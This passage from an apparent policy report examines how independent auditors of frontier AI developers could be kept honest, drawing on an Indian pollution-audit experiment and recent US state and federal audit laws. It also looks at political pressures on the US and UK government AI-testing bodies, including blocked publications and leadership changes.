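Duflo and colleagues introduced the first three changes together, so they can't say how much each one achieved. But reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped. The experiment lasted only two years, and over a longer period the colleges might have started colluding with the auditors. A tentative estimate put the cost of the reform at $1,300 per factory and the benefit at $7,300.

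The changes probably also strengthened one another. Suppose a lenient report wins an AI auditor $1 million in future business, and a recheck has a 10% chance of exposing it. The penalty would have to exceed $10 million to deter the auditor. If a lottery assigns auditors to clients, leniency wins no future business, so a much smaller penalty is enough unless the client offers a bribe.

### What the new laws and proposals would require

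Illinois's law, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, requires large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year from January 2028. The auditor must check whether they comply with the law and have adequate internal controls for doing so. Auditors must have technical expertise in AI safety, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says the law also has rules on conflicts of interest and on publishing the reports. The law firm Wilson Sonsini adds that auditors can see unredacted versions of what developers publish.

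An Illinois auditor could therefore discover that a company had broken its own safety framework, but the framework may be too weak for compliance to show that the company's models are safe. All twelve companies that Stelling and colleagues assessed scored below 25% for defining how much risk they would accept. Seven of the twelve scored zero for involving internal auditors, which leaves an outside auditor with less internal audit work to use.

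Other states have done less. New York's legislature passed a similar audit requirement, but it was dropped in negotiations that the industry heavily influenced, according to *Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026). California is creating a register of AI auditors and has asked a state agency to develop standards for them, while Virginia is studying how to license them (Transparency Coalition, *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*).

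The draft Great American AI Act, which two members of Congress released in June 2026, would also have auditors judge whether a developer's framework was good enough. The Commerce Department's AI testing centre, then called CAISI, would license them as "independent verification organisations". CAISI could revoke the licence of any auditor that lost its independence or used obsolete methods, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*. Developers with more than $500 million in revenue would need an audit every six months. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* adds that CAISI could order extra audits, for instance after a serious incident.

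The draft would also protect auditors from claims for losses caused by a model they had audited. Without that protection, most firms might turn down the job, because one catastrophe could bankrupt them. But the threat of ruin is supposed to help keep auditors honest. The Transparency Coalition, which campaigns for AI audits, gives the example of Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that collapsed after approving Enron's books. An AI auditor protected from such claims could still lose its reputation and its licence, but the threat to its licence would be credible only if CAISI were willing to revoke licences.

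On 23 July, the draft's sponsors introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, which the House referred to two committees the same day (LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026)). The bill would require annual independent audits of large developers and, for "very large" ones only, continuing assessment by a licensed verifier as well, according to BillTrack50's summary. OpenAI supports required audits, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

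The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, published in 2025, already asks the companies that sign it to have qualified outside evaluators test their riskiest models. A company can skip outside testing if its model is about as safe as one that has been through it, or if the company looked for an evaluator early and couldn't find one. In the second case, it has to allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The second exemption is realistic while evaluators are scarce, but it gives a reluctant company little reason to help the field grow.

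All these schemes leave the choice of auditor to the developer. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) instead proposes using federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. These are non-profit organisations that work mainly for the government. Under Executive Order 14409, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) sets the standard for which models the government should see early and decides which models meet it. The proposal would add the research centres as assessors but leave the final decision to federal agencies.

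These centres have secure buildings and technical staff, and their agreements with the government restrict outside work, so they don't depend on developers for money. But they depend on the Defense Department, which would appoint them and also contains the NSA, so they would be better placed to contradict OpenAI than to contradict the government.

### How AI audits compare with the Gujarat reform

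| Feature of the Gujarat reform | METR and Apollo now | Illinois law | Draft Great American AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone else picks the auditor | No | No | No, but the auditor needs a licence |
| The company doesn't pay the auditor | Yes for METR's evaluations | No | No |
| Someone rechecks a random sample | No | No state body oversees auditors | No, but CAISI could order extra audits |
| Accurate auditors earn more | No | No | No, but bad ones could lose their licence |
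| A regulator can punish the company | No | Yes, with fines of up to $3 million | Yes, with fines of up to $1 million a day |

The last row describes the regulator Gujarat had before the reform. Illinois has that and little else from the list, so its system will look more like Gujarat's failed system than the successful reform. Illinois does have stronger publication rules, and its auditors will have a few famous clients whom journalists watch closely. Duflo and colleagues note that auditors may care more about their reputation in a concentrated market, but doubt that this is enough without regulators.

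The draft Act would move toward this reform by letting CAISI charge fees to developers and auditors. Congress could also allow CAISI to pay auditors from a similar fund and assign them to companies. Yearly rotation would be wasteful, because an auditor might need months to understand how a developer trains and stores its models. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments in such cases, and two or three years might suit AI audits.

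Rechecking audits would be harder than it was in Gujarat. Two people who measure the same chimney with the same equipment should get similar numbers, but two competent teams can get different results from the same model because one gave it better tools or more time, so CAISI couldn't treat every disagreement as a sign of dishonesty. It could still reread a random sample of transcripts, rerun some tests exactly as the auditor ran them, and check that the auditor had actually seen the records it cited. That would catch fabricated work, which was much of the problem in Gujarat.

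### What governments would still have to do

The strongest argument for private auditors is practical, since they can pay more and hire faster than the civil service. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions Great American AI Act (discussion draft)* (2026) calls them "inherently more agile than a federal regulator". Auditors could also work inside companies for much of the year, checking the security and process claims that AISI's tests can't cover.

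But an official who decides whether an auditor's methods are obsolete has to know the current ones. Someone also has to define an acceptable level of catastrophic risk, and no auditor should do that on a client's behalf. And if an auditor calls a company's safeguards inadequate and the company's own expert disagrees, CAISI would need people who can tell who is right. Bank supervisors and the FAA both ran into trouble after delegating more than they could oversee.

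Auditors would save governments some testing staff, but fewer than simple arithmetic suggests. The earlier estimate was about 22 full-time staff to test 16 important models a year in four risk areas. If licensed auditors did that work and a government repeated a random 20% of it, the government would need between four and five staff by the same arithmetic. But four or five people can't cover biology, hacking, safeguards and unauthorised behaviour to a professional standard, since each test in the estimate needed a team of five. A credible checking team might need nearly as many specialists as before, though they would have more time for research and difficult cases. The government would also need people to handle licences and complaints.

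Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the non-profit board that has overseen the accountants of American public companies since Enron's collapse. This body could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and the government would approve its standards. It could probably pay better than a government department, but it would compete with government institutes, auditors and developers for the same scarce experts. For the first few years, new audit firms may weaken government testing by hiring away the people who do it.

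The threat to withdraw accreditation is also weak when there are few auditors. If only three firms can audit a frontier developer, banning one removes a third of the country's capacity, and the other two may not have time to take on the banned firm's clients. A government that could do some audits itself, or call on a federal research centre, would find it easier to ban a bad auditor.

Some checks shouldn't go to private auditors. Tests that depend on classified knowledge of weapons belong with government specialists or research centres that have the necessary clearances. Governments should probably also keep the tests that could stop a release, because companies will contest those results hardest and officials will have to defend them.

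### When everyone used to work together

AI evaluation is a small field, and people move between its organisations. Paul Christiano, who heads AI safety at the Commerce Department's testing centre, left OpenAI in 2021 and founded the Alignment Research Center. METR began as a team at the Center under Beth Barnes, who had also worked at OpenAI. If the Commerce Department's centre licensed METR to audit OpenAI, the licensing body, the auditor and the company would all have links to the same few people. They might be the right people for the job, but the public would have to take their independence on trust.

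Auditors and AI companies can also share funders. Apollo received some of its first money from Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, whose main donor, Dustin Moskovitz, was also an early investor in Anthropic. A donor has less control over an auditor than a paying client does, and nothing suggests that Moskovitz has influenced Apollo's findings. But an evaluator that depends on a few donors could still find it hard to publish something that upset one of them.

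Shared habits of thought may be a bigger danger than favouritism. People who learned to test models in the same teams are likely to use similar methods and miss similar problems. Governments could reduce this risk by requiring audit teams to include people from outside AI, such as accident investigators, weapons specialists and bank examiners.

Brundage and colleagues recommend that people wait before moving between industry and auditing, in either direction. The field has few specialists, and waiting periods would keep some of them from working. If specialists worked for three years on one side and then waited a year before switching, a quarter of them would be waiting at any time. Another rule would let them start work at once but bar them from working on their former employer's models for a few years. This would suit a large auditor better than a small one, which might have only one person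 who understands the subject.

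## Can a government evaluator publish unwelcome findings and be heeded?

A skilled testing body does the public little good if a politician can stop it from publishing, or if the people who decide about a model never ask what the tests found. A body that takes no money from developers can still lack independence, because politicians choose its director and set its budget. The US testing centre CAISSI, called CAISI until the autumn, shows how quickly these problems can arise.

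### Two directors in three months

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to lead CAISI, but he held the job for only four days. A department official said it had decided to move in a different direction (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*). A spokesman praised the "scientific leadership" of Burns's replacement, Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*, however, repeats a Washington Post report that the White House removed Burns after realising he had worked for Anthropic. The Pentagon had declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused it unrestricted use of its models.

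Burns would have had a conflict of interest in judging his former employer's models, but CAISI could have kept him off those tests. The department also didn't give a conflict of interest as its reason.

Fall resigned in July. A Commerce official said Fall's appointment had always been temporary, and the department expected to name a successor within weeks, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). In early November the centre still had no permanent director.

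CAISI's agreements with developers became less visible too. In May it announced that it would test models from Google, Microsoft and xAI before release and had renegotiated its older agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, as Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports. Later that month the Commerce Department deleted the part of its website describing the three new agreements. Transformer says the department gave no explanation.

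### Testing without publishing

On 9 June the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials, including national cyber director Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to stop publishing its model reviews while the government implemented a new executive order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the story. The instruction came amid concern that models such as Anthropic's Mythos could help people carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons. CAISI could still test models and work with other agencies. A White House spokeswoman called AI policy a "whole-of-government effort", which didn't explain why the public could no longer see the results.

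Members of both parties objected. Budd (2026), a Republican senator, supported a larger security role for the National Security Agency (NSA) but asked the White House to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible". He argued that CAISI's reports on Chinese models had helped American businesses avoid unsafe products. In August Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, asked the Commerce Department to explain specifically why it had blocked the reports, deleted the web page and removed the directors.

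NIST lists several publications by the centre since the halt, including assessments of three Chinese models (GLM-5.2, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3) and guidance on handling incidents during tests. American models appear in the Kimi K3 report mainly as a comparison group. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that the best of them completed an average of 28.5 of the 32 steps in AISI's simulated attack on a company network, compared with 17 for Kimi K3. So the centre could still publish evidence that American models were better at hacking than a Chinese one. But it has not published a separate assessment of any American model since the halt, so nobody outside the government knows whether it found a flaw that Anthropic or OpenAI had missed.

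Even the centre's reports on Chinese models may have become narrower. Khanna complained that the centre had reportedly stopped publishing results on propaganda and censorship in those models, although it was supposed to study both under the administration's own AI Action Plan.

### A withdrawal that bypassed the testers

Three days after the Journal's story, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. According to a U.S. Senate (2026) letter signed by five Democrats, the order took effect at once and covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. Anthropic couldn't reliably check its users' nationality, so within hours it switched off both models for everyone. The department let selected partners use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June.

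The department cited a national security concern without disclosing it. The senators say that it later emerged as the discovery of a narrow jailbreak.

CAISI was set up to judge things like how much a jailbreak matters. According to Transformer, it seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before the order, and Fall was reportedly briefed on what the model could do, but the tests had little influence on the decision. Transformer describes the decision as the outcome of a struggle between presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) adds that Amazon had raised concerns about Anthropic's safety with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who doesn't oversee AI testing. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the order, and a senior administration official defended him to Axios as "fixing a problem."

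He may have been. CAISI's results might have supported the order or shown that it was an overreaction, but the centre published nothing about them. That was awkward for the government as well as for Anthropic. If the danger was serious, a short public finding from the government's own testers would have been the best defence of such a drastic order.

### One official sets the standard and applies it

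Executive Order 14409 gave the leading role in testing to other agencies. Under the order (Federal Register, 2026), the Treasury, the NSA and the government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, are to develop a classified benchmark of AI models' "advanced cyber capabilities" and set the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The government then asks developers to show it these models before release. The commerce secretary, acting through NIST's director, is only consulted. The director of the NSA makes the final decision on each model. *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (Ropes & Gray, 2026) notes that the NSA is an intelligence agency, not a civilian regulator.

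The Federation of American Scientists objects that the NSA director both helps set the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. If the threshold is too high, a dangerous model will never enter the process, and nobody outside will know that it should have. The benchmark also covers only hacking, so a model with alarming capabilities in biology could still fall below the threshold.

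Many regulators both write standards and apply them, as the FDA does when it issues guidance on the evidence it wants from drug trials and then judges the trials. Drug companies can read that guidance, appeal a decision within the agency and go to court. The NSA's standard, by contrast, is secret, which makes it much harder to show that the director applied it wrongly or treated two companies differently. The Federation's proposal to bring in federally funded research centres as assessors would help even if the benchmark stayed classified, because their staff can hold security clearances.

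Keeping the benchmark secret is reasonable. Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* explains that publishing it could help adversaries learn which exploits the government can and can't detect. Developers could also train their models on the questions, deliberately or by accident.

The argument is weaker for the rest of the testing framework. In August the administration briefed a group of invited companies on the framework and told them it would not be published. It was expected to contain rules on matters such as confidentiality, intellectual property and insider threats, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026), and the White House declined to comment on keeping it private. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) quotes Chris McGuire of the Council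 on Foreign Relations, who objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. Companies that missed the briefing may also be reluctant to volunteer for a process they can't read about, a concern reported in Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026).

The government also has not published criteria for the "trusted partners" that can use new models early. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) describes a CNBC report that by July the government was choosing which organisations got access to some models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The White House called participation voluntary, but CNBC's sources disagreed. The Federation wants NIST to publish the criteria, and doing so would not reveal how to hack anything.

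### Moving closer to the president

In October the administration planned to have three senior CAISSI officials report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. The stated reason, according to Reuters, was that coordination problems with the Commerce Department had shown the need to bring CAISSI's leaders closer to White House decisions on AI. A Commerce official said that Lutnick himself had invited the two men six months earlier to help manage the centre.

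In November, two former government officials told the Associated Press, in a story carried by ABC News, that CAISSI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that the White House might alter or mute findings to please the industry. The White House did not answer specific questions about CAISSI, but said that Trump had commissioned a report on AI risks and would ensure continued American leadership.

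Others told the Associated Press that the move could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. The events of June partly support this view, since CAISI was then two levels down in the Commerce Department and its tests hardly mattered. Officials working alongside the president's advisers could at least tell them how serious a jailbreak was before the advisers acted on it.

However, Cairncross had helped stop CAISI's reports, so the officials would gain access to the White House by working for someone who had already restricted what they could publish. The arrangement would also be informal, so if an adviser asked for a softer conclusion in conversation, there may be no record for Congress to find. A formal reporting line to the same people would be safer, because Congress could at least ask who had seen a draft and what they had changed.

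### AISI has influence, but no guarantee of it

AISI is a directorate of a British ministry and has no powers of its own, so formally it is hardly more independent than CAISI. But it has had much better relations with the people in charge. Jade Leung advised the prime minister on AI while she was AISI's chief technology officer, and Transformer says AISI appears to have more influence across government than its American counterpart, partly through its work with the National Cyber Security Centre.

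These connections have helped AISI to be heard, and they haven't stopped it from publishing unwelcome findings. It published an account of the Mythos 5 incident, which embarrassed both Anthropic and AISI, and Andy Burnham published its warning that current safety techniques might not be adequate. But Burnham was about to call for international action on AI, so the warning suited him. A harder test would be a finding that undermined something ministers wanted. For example, the British government has signed partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI to explore using their models in public services, and AISI might conclude that one of those models was unsafe to use there.

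Ministers can also change what AISI studies. When they renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025, they announced that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Narrowing its focus may have been a sensible use of limited staff, but Parliament didn't have to approve the decision.

Developers' influence over AISI's publications is harder to assess. AISI gets unreleased models through voluntary agreements, and little is public about whether a company can delay a report or remove passages from it. A company could reasonably ask AISI to withhold the details of an unfixed flaw, but it shouldn't be able to stop AISI from reporting that it found one. AISI could settle the question by releasing the clauses on publication, even if the rest of each agreement stayed private.

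### Testers who come from the labs and go back

People also move from government testing bodies to the companies. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of what is now CAISI, joined Anthropic in 2025. Nothing suggests that she had favoured the company, but a tester who hopes for such a job has a reason to avoid annoying potential employers.

Research on other agencies shows that the prospect of a job in industry can make officials either softer or tougher. In *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (2018), Tabakovic and Wollmann studied US patent examiners. Examiners who later joined private firms had granted significantly more patents to their future employers than to other applicants. They were also lenient towards other firms that might have hired them, especially in years when those firms were recruiting. The patents they granted attracted fewer citations, which suggests that the examiners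 had approved weaker inventions.

*The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (2015), by deHaan, Kedia and colleagues, found nearly the opposite among lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator. It followed 336 lawyers through 284 civil cases about misleading company accounts between 1990 and 2007. Those who later joined law firms that defended such companies had generally got tougher results while in government, probably because winning cases advertised their skill. The study also found some evidence of leniency, notably among lawyers based in Washington.

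The difference may lie in what future employers want. A government tester who found a clever jailbreak would probably impress an AI developer, since it employs people to do the same thing. The developer might be less keen to hire someone who had argued that its most profitable model should stay off the market. If so, hopes of a job would encourage testers to find flaws that a company can fix, and discourage them from concluding that a model shouldn't be released. Nobody has tested this on AI evaluators, and there are still too few of them for a convincing study.

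Restrictions on former officials affect behaviour. Some US federal employees face limits on contacting their old agency after they leave, but only if their salary was above a threshold. In *Closing the Revolving Door* (2022), Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao used federal payroll records to look for people who stayed just below it. They estimated that in the agencies with the most power over well-paying industries, 32% of regulators did so, giving up about 5% of their potential pay. People evidently value their prospects in industry enough to avoid a restriction when they can, so a rule for AI testers should apply at every salary.

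### Protections that governments could copy

The head of the Government Accountability Office serves a single 15-year term, and only Congress can remove them. A fixed term would have made it harder to replace Burns after four days. But the accountability office is part of Congress, while CAISSI is part of the executive branch, where the Supreme Court has repeatedly let President Trump dismiss officials whose terms were supposed to protect them. Congress could house a testing body itself, though it closed its own Office of Technology Assessment. Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility, which produces the official economic forecasts, is a useful model because the finance minister can't appoint or dismiss its chair without the consent of a parliamentary committee.

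The UK's Office for Budget Responsibility shows why a duty to publish needs careful drafting. The law required it to issue regular forecasts, but it couldn't publish an assessment on its own initiative. In September 2022 the government announced large tax cuts without asking for a forecast, and financial markets reacted badly. Parliament changed the law in 2024 to let the office publish its own assessment if a government announces large tax or spending measures without a forecast. AISI could have a similar right to report on any important model, even if no minister or developer had asked.

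A public list of every model tested would make suppression easier to spot. Suppose an evaluator tests 100 models and finds serious problems in 30, but ministers block 20 of those 30 reports. The public sees serious problems in 10 of 80 reports, or one in eight, when the true figure is nearly one in three. With a list, everyone would know that 20 reports were missing and could ask why. A government could require any official who withheld a finding on security grounds to sign the decision, show the full report to a cleared committee of legislators, and review the decision after, say, 90 days. In the meantime, the testers could often publish their verdict without explaining how to repeat the attack.

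Separate funding would help protect an evaluator from pressure by both ministers and companies. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission recovers most of its budget through fees on the companies it oversees. Frontier developers could pay a similar levy, set by law so that no company could reduce its contribution after a bad report. Legislators would still control the total, and they should not attach review deadlines like those that came with the FDA's fees.

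The AI Security and Innovation Act would write CAISI's role into law, and Transformer expects this to partly insulate CAISI from political pressure. A law cannot make a president take advice, but it can require officials to respond to it. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air crashes, cannot change aviation rules, but the transportation secretary must reply in writing to its safety recommendations within 90 days and explain any refusal. A similar rule for AI, with a shorter deadline, would have required Lutnick to say whether CAISI's tests supported the withdrawal of Anthropic's models.
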